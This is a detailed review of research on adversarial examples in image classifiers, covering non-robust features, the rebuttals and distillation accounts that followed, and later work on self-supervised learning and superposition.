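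The random-label result also holds for medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports above-chance accuracy on all five collections it tested, which include X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides. On PathMNIST, which has nine classes, the network trained on relabelled images reached 59.2%, against 11% for guessing. Doubling the attack limit from 4 to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale didn't change the overall result. However, visible traces of the target class could have contributed to the accuracy, because the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels and the study didn't include a fixed-shift set of the kind used in 2019.

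The same study tested how these features hold up under ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise or compression. On PathMNIST, a normally trained network's accuracy fell from 88.6% on clean images to 24.9% on corrupted ones, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. One of the five collections, a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, didn't follow this pattern. On the others, the features that raised accuracy on familiar data seem to have made the network less reliable on unfamiliar data, even without an attacker. Adversarial training can change a network in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to non-robust features alone.

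### Why the robust set doesn't make networks fully robust

The robust set held up less well than the relabelled sets. Crawford and colleagues attacked their networks with a limit on each pixel value, and ordinary training on the robust set gave much less protection than adversarial training:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Attack limit 3/255 | Attack limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
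| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a straight-line length of 1.74, about three and a half times the longest change allowed in 2019, so the 2.0% doesn't contradict the earlier figures. But a network trained only on the features of an adversarially trained network withstands almost none of these attacks, even though the adversarially trained network itself withstands most of them.

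Ilyas and colleagues had already found a gap between training and test accuracy under their weaker attacks, and had partly explained it. Under attacks of length 0.25, their network correctly classified 77.3% of its own training images, 62.5% of new images rebuilt the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test images. About half of the 29-point drop came from the usual difficulty of generalizing to new images, and the rest from the difference between rebuilt and natural images.

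Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that even the apparent robustness could be misleading. They trained four kinds of network on a robust dataset and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. One simple network kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, some of which don't use gradients. None of the four kept more than 0.4% under AutoAttack, while adversarially trained versions kept between 19% and 35%.

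According to Tsilivis and colleagues, the networks had become extremely confident about the images they classified correctly. The loss around those images was almost flat, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow, even though small changes to the images could still cause errors. Ilyas and colleagues had tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second attack with a different loss, and neither lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. But both attacks follow gradients, so they could have missed the same weakness.

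*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* points out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without random crops or flips. In its own tests with AutoAttack at 4/255, a network trained on the robust set kept 4.3% accuracy without augmentation and about 12.8% with crops, flips and colour changes. Augmentation improved robustness, but accuracy under attack remained low.

The paper concludes that non-robust features aren't the only source of vulnerability, because removing them from the data should otherwise have eliminated it. On this account, part of the weakness comes from the network and how it learns, so a defence has to address the model as well as the data. The paper also found that the robust set gave little protection under other training methods.

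Crawford and colleagues think the robust set still contains non-robust features. A network might detect a cat's ear, for example, by adding up many fine edges, each of which an attacker could easily reverse. Rebuilding the ear in an image would also rebuild those edges, and a new network could learn to use them in a fragile way. The robust set assumes that gradient descent can copy robust features without copying non-robust ones, and this would make that assumption false. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* provides some support, with evidence that at least some non-robust features respond to the same patterns in the data as robust ones.

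To test their explanation, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with different random starting parameters and checked how they reacted to attacks on the original network. An attack that exploits a defect in one network should barely affect the others, but one that changes a feature they all use should make them classify the image differently. The reaction score is near 0 when the other networks barely react, and 1 when they react as strongly as they would to natural images of two different classes.

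At 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on the robust set scored below 0.1, so most of the attacks seemed to change shared features. Crawford and colleagues also used this network to rebuild the training images again, and the results looked like their starting images, much as in the non-robust set.

This is fairly good evidence that fragile features had returned and that defects in individual networks did not cause the collapse at 8/255. But the comparison networks came from the same training procedure, so they could share a defect, and a shared defect would score like a feature. Weaker attacks also scored differently. At 3/255, where the gap is already large, 40.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1.

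In practice, the two explanations differ less than they seem to. Crawford and colleagues argue that a data set alone can't determine which features a network learns, because the way the network processes its inputs also matters. If they are right, cleaning the data won't be enough. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reaches the same conclusion.

### How far the design reaches

The relabelled sets provide strong evidence that some adversarial changes contain real information about natural images. A pattern that the original network had picked up by chance from its training images wouldn't help a new network classify photographs that neither had seen. The attacks also followed the original network's gradients, so they must have changed patterns that network responds to.

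It is harder to say how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns. The 63.3% accuracy from the random-label set can't be read as a share of the 95.3% from normal training, because different features can provide the same information. In the example of the 900 weak cues, those cues alone give 99.87% accuracy, and the strong cue alone gives 95%.

The new network's accuracy also does not show what proportion of adversarial examples exploit real patterns, because the network learns from the whole set at once. If only a third of the altered images contained a useful pattern and the rest exploited defects of the original network, the new network could still learn from that third and do well on the test. Finding the proportion requires looking at individual attacks, including those that fool one network but not others.

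## Experiments that separate predictive features from defects of one network

An adversarial change that carries real information about its target class can look the same as one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network, and both can fool that network equally well. In August 2019, several researchers published comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with experiments that helped distinguish the two kinds of change. Engstrom and colleagues replied to each comment.

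### Faint traces of visible features

A network trained on the random-label set might learn partly from faint traces of visible features that the attack adds. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can move it by 0.1. Half the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose feature value the attack raises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose value it raises to −0.9. The feature therefore averages +0.1 over images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over images labelled "dog". The correlation is weak, but a classifier that learns it will give the feature a positive weight and then label every ordinary cat and dog correctly.

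Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn this way. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one per class, each a weighted sum of pixel values. Because the features are linear, he could prove that an attack of length 0.25 would leave at least 80% of the classifier's test predictions unchanged. He then trained a new linear classifier that received only these ten numbers for each image. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training on the random-label set, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-shift set, which is less than the 10% expected from guessing.

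Goh gives these figures as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% matches the CIFAR-10 result for the fixed-shift set, but the CIFAR-10 result for the random-label set is 63.3%. The 88% may be the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, or the 87.7% that networks reached on CIFAR-10 after training on the separate non-robust set. Measured against 63.3%, the robust linear features recover 37% of the accuracy instead of 27%.

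Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since robust features from a deep network might recover more. His numbers are close to those Ilyas and colleagues got from the control sets they built with an adversarially trained network. Goh advises caution about the random-label result but finds no evidence of leakage in the fixed-shift set. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say possible leakage was one of their main reasons for building that set.

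### Attacks that fool only one network

When PGD turns a dog into a "plane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. That change carries real information about planes. Nakkiran wanted attacks that carried none. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the attacked network $f$, each from different random starting parameters, and searched for changes that lower

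$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong label. The second favors changes that keep the ten other networks $f_i$ on the correct label $y$. A bluer sky would make all eleven networks more likely to predict "plane", so the attack has to find changes that affect only the attacked network.

Suppose the attacked network scores cats and dogs by $s + 50t + 50u$. Shape $s$ and texture $t$ are informative, but $u$ is zero in every natural photograph and got its large weight by accident. The other networks also use $s$ and $t$, but their accidental weights are on other features. To make the attacked network classify a cat as a dog, PGD lowers both $t$ and $u$, while Nakkiran's attack lowers $u$ and leaves $t$ unchanged or even raises it.

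He tested whether each attack also caused a newly trained network, not one of the ten, to predict the chosen wrong label. He then built a fixed-shift set from each kind of attack, trained a new network on it, and counted how often that network gave ordinary test images the correct label and how often it gave them the shifted one.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools attacked network | Fools fresh network | Trained on attacks: correct label | Trained on attacks: shifted label |
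|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack works almost as often as PGD on the network it targets, so nearly every image has an adversarial bug within these limits. But the changes barely affect other networks, and a network trained on the changed images learns to associate their visible content with the wrong labels.

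The 2.5% accuracy is slightly ambiguous, because the second term of the loss rewards the attack for adding features of the true class. In a fixed-shift set, those features would push a new network further towards the shifted label. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with both fixed-shift and random labels. The fixed-shift version gave 7.8%. In the random-label version, features of the true class don't predict the label, so they can't bias the new network in the same way. That network reached 11.3% accuracy, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. These attacks therefore seem to carry almost no usable information about the target class.

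Crawford and colleagues also found that simple image transformations usually undo attacks made with Nakkiran's method. They applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to images that had been attacked with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Images attacked with PGD were still classified with the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images attacked with Nakkiran's method were classified with the attacker's label only 3.9% of the time, and with their correct label 85.7% of the time.

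Engstrom and colleagues accept that Nakkiran built adversarial examples out of bugs, but argue that his result strengthens their explanation of transfer. In their comparison of five network designs, attacks transferred better to designs that learned more from the fixed-shift set. Nakkiran's attacks roughly fit this trend, since they hardly transfer and a new network learns almost nothing from them. His result is a better test than the original comparison because he deliberately changed the attack and kept the network design the same.

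### Which association the new networks learn

In the same reply, Engstrom and colleagues claim that networks trained on the fixed-shift set generalize better from the non-robust features than from the visible content. They argue that if PGD had leaked only a little non-robust information, the networks would mostly have followed the visible content. Their figures support this, since the networks predicted the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time.

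Nakkiran's figures are less favourable. Under the attack of length 2.5, his network gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. Under the limit of 8/255 per pixel value, it gave the shifted label more often, 40.4% against 23.7%. The reply doesn't discuss this reversal.

The type of limit alone can't explain it. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, also limited the change to each pixel value, but their CIFAR-10 network gave 51.5% of test images the correct label after training on a fixed-shift set, so no other label could have been more common. They used a different network design, and design, attack and training recipe probably all affect which association dominates. The claim about preference is therefore too general. But the case for useful non-robust features doesn't depend on that claim,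 since 23.7% is more than nine times the 2.5% that Nakkiran got from attacks without such features.

Nakkiran also points out that an attacker could use the original result to sabotage training. Suppose someone makes small changes to every bird photograph that push a classifier towards "cat", but keeps the label "bird". A network trained on these pictures learns that faint cat patterns mean "bird", and then labels ordinary cats as birds. The labels would look correct to a person checking the training data. Nakkiran infers from the original 43.7% that changes of length 0.5 could make a CIFAR-10 network give such shifted labels at that rate.

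### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's other example shows that a network can become fragile even if the data contain no fragile pattern for it to learn. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every pixel value −1) or all white (every value +1). He adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each value and gives 10% of the images the wrong label. The average pixel value separates black images from white ones even after an attacker has shifted every value by nearly 0.9.

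A standard image network was trained on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 per value was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When training was stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The difference comes from memorizing the wrong labels. Any two white squares differ by at most 0.2 in each value, but some are labeled "black". To fit those labels, the network has to output "black" for one white square and "white" for others right beside it. Its output must therefore change steeply over short distances, which an attacker can exploit. With clean labels or less training, nothing in training forces the output to change this steeply.

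Nakkiran says this problem has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based on the geometry of the data. It does have one under the 2019 definition, because the overfitted network's score predicts the label on ordinary squares and reverses under a tiny change. This weakness led him to call the definition vacuous.

Engstrom and colleagues welcome the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They deny that they ever ruled out bugs, and say they did not intend to claim that "Adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset". The final version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues mentions Nakkiran's attacks in a footnote.

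They do insist that the data play a part, and cite the robust set as proof that changing only the images can make ordinary training produce a robust network. Later tests of that set with stronger attacks weakened this argument. The squares are arguably better evidence that the data matter, since the same kind of network is fragile or robust depending on whether some of the labels are wrong.

### Learning from wrong labels without an attack

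*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, to 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the first network's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

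Wallace also tried images from an unrelated task. A network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labeled every picture in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, with a digit. A dress might be labeled "8", for example. A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels recognized 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

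Wallace explains both results as distillation, the transfer of one network's behaviour to another through its outputs. A trained network's wrong labels reflect what it has learned. For example, a network that labels a horse on grass a "frog" may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and training a new network on that label passes the association on. He argues that training on relabelled adversarial examples is a special case of learning from such errors, and that the new network learns because the labels contain information about the original one.

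In a smaller example, Wallace placed 32 points at random in a square and gave each a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. He altered each point so that the network mislabelled it, then trained a new network on the altered points with those wrong labels. The new network gave 23 of the original points their original labels, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. Because the original labels were random, the new network can't have found a predictive feature, and had instead partly copied the original network's decision boundary.

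### How the changes carry the original network

A linear classifier shows why this copying works. Suppose the original network labels an input by the sign of $w \cdot x$. An attacker picks a label $t$ at random, +1 or −1, and moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ towards it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, t\, \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

With the simplest loss, a new linear classifier's weights move in the direction of the average of $t$ times the input. Because $t^2 = 1$, that average is

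$$\mathbb{E}[t\,x'] = \mathbb{E}[t\,x] + \epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The labels are unrelated to the original images, so $\mathbb{E}[t\,x]$ is zero and only a multiple of the original weights remains. If $w$ is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the attack adds (0.3, 0.4) to every input labelled +1 and subtracts it from every input labelled −1. The new weights point along (0.3, 0.4), the same direction as (3, 4).

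A finite training set leaves some random error in the first term. If the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images vary by about 0.25 around their means, a typical image lies at a distance of about 14 from the average image. Averaging over 50,000 random labels reduces the random error to 14/√50,000, or about 0.06, which is roughly an eighth of the 0.5 that the attack contributes.

With two classes and a fixed shift, $t$ is always the opposite of the true label, so the first term points towards the wrong answer on ordinary images. This term doesn't shrink as the data set grows. The new classifier copies the original only if the attack contributes more than the visible content does, which helps explain why networks trained on the fixed-shift set reach lower accuracy.

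The derivation works for any $w$, good or bad. Suppose the original score is $s + 50t$ and the texture $t$ is zero in every natural photograph. The attack still moves shape and texture in the proportion 1 to 50, so with unlimited data the new classifier would copy both weights and classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly by their shape. A random-label set could therefore produce an accurate network even though the texture was a pure defect. In practice the shape signal might be too faint, because an attack of length 0.1 moves shape by only 0.002, while the random error from 50,000 images is about 0.0045. This possibility is still another reason to put more weight on the fixed-shift set.

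Kumano and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, trained for an unlimited time on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. Earlier work had shown that the decision boundary of such a network is linear, with a direction $w$ that is a weighted sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. An attack along $w$ therefore adds a faint blend of the whole training set to each image. If $t_n$ is the label that the attacker gave to image $x_n$, the new network labels an input $z$ by the sign of

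$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda_n t_n\,(x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda_n} + \epsilon\,\frac{w \cdot z}{\|w\|}$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. The first part comes from the wrongly labelled images and the second from the attack. With random labels, and for an input that is weakly related to all the training images, the first part shrinks relative to the second at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of images. The two networks then agree. They can disagree on inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest, which is uncommon in a test set.

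The theorem also covers attacks on images of pure noise, which contain no visible objects that could affect the result. In experiments with such images, the new networks recognized 28% to 33% of handwritten digits and 26% to 30% of the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, about three times as many as guessing would. On CIFAR-10 they did no better than chance, perhaps because noise is too unlike photographs. The method also worked to some extent when the attack changed only a few pixels, reaching 54.9% accuracy with CIFAR-10 photographs and random labels.

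The proof requires the permitted change to shrink as the training set grows, and it requires training images to be nearly at right angles to one another, which real photographs aren't. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops both conditions and allows any distribution of data, but requires a network so wide that training barely changes its individual units. The attack on an image is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder, and training images similar to the attacked one get more weight. The new network agrees with the original on an input if the input is far enough from both networks' decision boundaries and the main terms of their scores have the same sign.

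The required width grows with the square of the input dimension, which would mean millions of units for CIFAR-10, but about 100 units were enough in tests on 100-dimensional artificial data. A larger limitation, which Kumano and colleagues acknowledge, is that such a shallow network can only pass on blends of raw images. Deep networks learn more abstract features, which attacks on them probably exploit too.

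### What distillation leaves unexplained

Both theorems are about agreement between two networks and don't require either network to be right. Kumano and colleagues illustrate this with an original network trained on noise images with random labels. A new network trained on attacked noise reproduced up to 99% of those labels. As in Wallace's example with 32 points, the original network had memorized labels with no pattern behind them, and the new network recovered them.

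This doesn't undermine the main result of Ilyas and colleagues, because memorized labels would be useless on their test photographs. In their reply to Wallace, Engstrom and colleagues similarly argue that since their experiments work across network designs, the new network must be copying features rather than parameters, and it will do well on new photographs only if those features generalize. They say their hypothesis predicts exactly this kind of distillation.

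They also reject the idea that any sufficiently large set of labels from a network is enough to reconstruct it. That is true of a linear classifier, but two deep networks can agree on a whole training set and still differ on other inputs. Nakkiran's dataset is the best evidence for this. The attacked network's predictions match almost all of the dataset's labels, as they do for the PGD dataset, yet a new network trained on it doesn't recover the original's behaviour. Distillation alone therefore can't explain why training works on the PGD dataset and fails on Nakkiran's.

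Wallace is right that learning from wrong labels doesn't require adversarial changes. His experiments also show that it doesn't require non-robust features, since a green background is clearly visible. So a network's success after training on wrong labels shows only that the original network's features generalize. The evidence that some of those features are non-robust comes from the limit on the attack and, in the fixed-shift set, from visible content that would lead to wrong predictions.

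*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), a rival geometric account, explains the same experiment in terms of decision boundaries. It compares a network trained on clean pictures of cats and guacamole with one trained on attacked, wrongly labelled versions, and finds that their boundaries are very similar. This similarity fits the theorems of Kumano and colleagues, but it would also arise if the second network had learned the first one's features.

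### Sorting individual attacks

Nakkiran searched for bugs on purpose, so his results don't show how often an ordinary attack finds one. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this in 2026. They used the same reaction score as in their tests of the robust set. To compute it, they averaged the predicted probabilities of the four comparison networks, and compared this average for the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$:

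$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{JS}\left(F(x), F(x')\right)}{\text{typical JS between natural images of the two classes}}$$

Here $F$ is the averaged prediction, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The two classes are the image's true class and the one the attacker produced. Confident networks give larger distances, and dividing by the typical distance corrects for this.

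Suppose there are two classes and the four networks typically give a natural image's own class a probability of 90%. An attack on a cat that lowers their average probability of "cat" from 90% to 85% scores about 0.09. An attack that lowers it to 50%, the point where they would change their answer, scores about 0.53. Crawford and colleagues use several cut-offs to identify bugs, the highest of which is 0.10. A score below that means the other networks hardly reacted. Some attacks with higher scores would also fail to transfer.

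The table gives results for 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10. It also includes networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that keeps the loss low when the network's parameters change slightly.

| Limit per pixel value | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successful attacks below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: successful attacks below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
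| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With ordinary training, most successful attacks at the smallest limit exploit bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature, but that PGD tends to reverse features once the limit is large enough. The pattern was similar for photographs of house numbers, where the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

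The percentages count only successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at the smallest limit. The network's accuracy without an attack was 94.1%, so a limit of 1/255 caused new errors on about 28% of images. Bugs account for roughly 18% of all images at that limit and about 36% at 3/255, so the absolute number of bugs PGD finds rises before it falls.

The bugs are still present at 8/255, despite the 0.2% figure. Any change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, and at 8/255 Nakkiran fooled his network on 98.6% of images with attacks that almost never transferred. The 0.2% reflects which weakness PGD uses when several are available, so a different attack on the same network could give a very different percentage.

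SAM provides some evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. It more than halved the share of bugs at 1/255 and 3/255, but did not protect the features that the networks shared. An attack needed an average length of 0.38 to change those features with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. However, Crawford and colleagues also trained the four comparison networks with SAM, so if SAM makes networks more alike, scores would rise even if every defect remained. But accuracy under the weakest attack also rose, from 66.5% to 79.1%, which suggests that SAM removed some defects.

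The method assumes that features are what separately trained networks have in common. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that image networks trained from different starting points learn similar decision boundaries. They warn that the assumption may fail for network designs or data sets where results vary a lot between training runs, and add that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

The assumption can fail in two ways. A useful pattern would count as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned it, and a defect would count as a feature if all five shared it. With the black and white squares, for example, networks that had memorized the same wrongly labelled squares might develop steep slopes in the same places. An attack on one would then fool the others and get a high score, even though the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit.

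## Evidence from self-supervised networks, network internals and human observers

Networks trained in the same way can share the same defects, so agreement between them can't show whether a fragile pattern comes from the photographs or from the training method. Researchers have therefore looked for the same patterns in networks that learn without labels and in people. Others have studied how networks store features, because the way they are stored might cause some of the fragility.

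### Four ways of training a network

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* compares supervised training, in which a network learns to predict labels, with three kinds of self-supervised training, which use only the images. In contrastive learning, the network receives two altered copies of each photograph, such as cropped or recoloured versions, and learns to produce similar lists of numbers for the two copies and dissimilar lists for different photographs. In masked image modelling, the network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from an image.

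The researchers used supervised networks to build robust and non-robust sets, following Ilyas and colleagues, and then trained new networks on each set with all four methods. To measure how useful the features were, they froze each self-supervised network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using the labels of the set the network had learned from. Because some methods do worse than others on any data, they divided the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on ordinary images. For example, if contrastive training gave 80% with ordinary images and 40% with the non-robust set, the score would be 0.5.

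In 2019, the two kinds of feature had looked about equally useful with supervised training on CIFAR-10. With contrastive training, the robust set scored 0.791, its lowest across the four methods, while the non-robust set scored 0.433 and fell to 0.307 with another method. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The robust set scored 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with a diffusion model, while the non-robust set scored 0.645 and 0.141.

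Attacks followed the same pattern. Those built against one supervised network also fooled supervised networks of other designs, but attacks transferred poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both had the same design.

The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. It compares them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images so that a network learns to connect it with a label. On this view, a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training.

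### What a defender of the hypothesis can answer

The backdoor comparison is weak. A planted mark doesn't appear in natural photographs, so a network that had learned only the mark would fail on them. Non-robust features, however, help networks classify unaltered natural photographs.

The scores could also be low even though the features are real, because self-supervised training does little to make a network keep faint patterns. The researchers limited the changes in their non-robust set to a length of 0.5. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image vary by about 0.25 around their means, a change of that length accounts for roughly a thousandth of the variation in the image. A network trained to rebuild pixels can ignore it with almost no increase in error. Contrastive training actively discourages any feature that cropping or recolouring would destroy. A supervised network trained on the same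 set has to learn the faint pattern, because nothing else predicts the labels.

A pattern can therefore be real and informative even if networks trained by some methods never learn it. A barcode identifies a product, but a network that learns to fill in missing parts of shop photographs may never learn to read one. The 2019 definition of usefulness doesn't depend on the training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* sets a higher standard, and much of the disagreement is about which standard should define "useful".

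The scores are also higher than "largely useless" suggests. With 200 classes, guessing gives 0.5% accuracy. If a diffusion model reached 25% after training on ordinary images, guessing would score 0.02 (0.5/25), well below the non-robust set's 0.141.

The best evidence for the defence may be in an appendix to the paper. The researchers repeated the experiment with non-robust features taken from the self-supervised networks. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network responded to it as it did to a particular photograph, though the result still looked like noise to a person. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%.

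| Source of the features | Supervised training | Contrastive training | Masked image modelling | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The features mostly worked best with the method they came from, as expected from the paper's argument. But the 60.0% result shows that a network trained without labels can also learn informative patterns that look like noise to people.

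Ilyas and colleagues would also predict this poor transfer of attacks for networks that rely on different fragile features. Some of the gap came from how the researchers built the attacks. Attacking the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's description of an image away from the original one, cut accuracy to 33.2%, and attacking the classification loss directly cut it to 0.8%.

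The comparison narrows the original claim. Photographs contain many faint patterns that predict the label, and the training method affects which of them a network relies on. An attack on a supervised network therefore reveals the fragile patterns that networks learn under supervised training, and other learners may make little use of them.

### More features than units

A layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each unit. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across the units. A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This is called superposition, and it works well on ordinary data because only a few features are active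 in any one image.

Suppose a layer with 100 units stores 101 features. Each of the first 100 has a unit to itself. The last feature, which detects a cat's ear, is spread over all the units with a weight of 0.1 on each. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the network reads the ear as

$$\text{reading} = a_{\text{ear}} + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{100} a_i$$

An image with only an ear gives a reading of 1. An image with no ear but three other features at full strength gives 0.3, which the network can filter out with a threshold of 0.5.

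Suppose an attacker can change the strength of each feature by at most 0.1. Raising the ear feature adds 0.1 to the reading, and raising the other hundred adds 1.0. An image with none of these features would then give a reading of 1.1, which is higher than the reading for a real ear. If the ear had its own direction, the attacker could raise the reading to only 0.1.

Small changes add up here, as they did with the 900 weak cues. But each of those cues carried a little information about the label, while these hundred features may have nothing to do with cats.

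### Experiments on superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests this idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to recover them. Such networks store more features when each one occurs rarely, so the researchers varied superposition across 30 networks by changing how often the features occurred. Attacks did more damage to networks that stored more features per unit, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the experiment. The exception was a dip in vulnerability among networks that stored features in opposite pairs.

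Changing how often features occur also changes the data on which the networks are attacked. The researchers argue that this should have made the networks with more superposition look safer, so it can't explain the result. They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per unit. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much average overlap as the adversarially trained one.

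The evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is weaker because nobody knows how to control superposition there. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training also teaches a network to stop using fragile features. If that leaves fewer features to store, superposition would fall even if it had never caused the vulnerability.

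In the last stage of ResNet-18, ordinary images activated 126 dictionary features on average, while images attacked with PGD activated 351. This is consistent with an attack that changes many features slightly. Another possible explanation is that describing any unfamiliar activity might take more features, although a weaker one-step attack raised the count only to 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could check the correct label after every attack. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network passes the input through a narrow layer. When this layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered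 the network's answer also altered the correct label. Attacks succeeded when the layer had fewer units than there were classes.

They also worked out what the best attack should look like. If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads class $c$, the most effective change $\delta$ of a given length satisfies

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}\left(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{true}}\right)$$

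Each input number should change in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, even if that number is evidence for neither class. The changes that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Results on the same task may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different starting parameters arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for some classes tended to appear together in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

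Stevinson and colleagues then trained image networks with a narrow layer just before the final decision. They used the overlaps in this layer to predict how an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car, for example, would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two units but only 0.16 with ten. The two-unit network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the ten-unit network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100.

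A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so overlap between classes explains little about attacks on a CIFAR-10 network whose last layer has enough dimensions. However, networks don't always use all the dimensions available. In a network with no narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These tests cover only the final layer, and overlap in earlier layers could matter too.

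### Rival or mechanism

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* takes seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues say instead that superposition is enough to cause them but isn't necessary, and that their account complements existing explanations.

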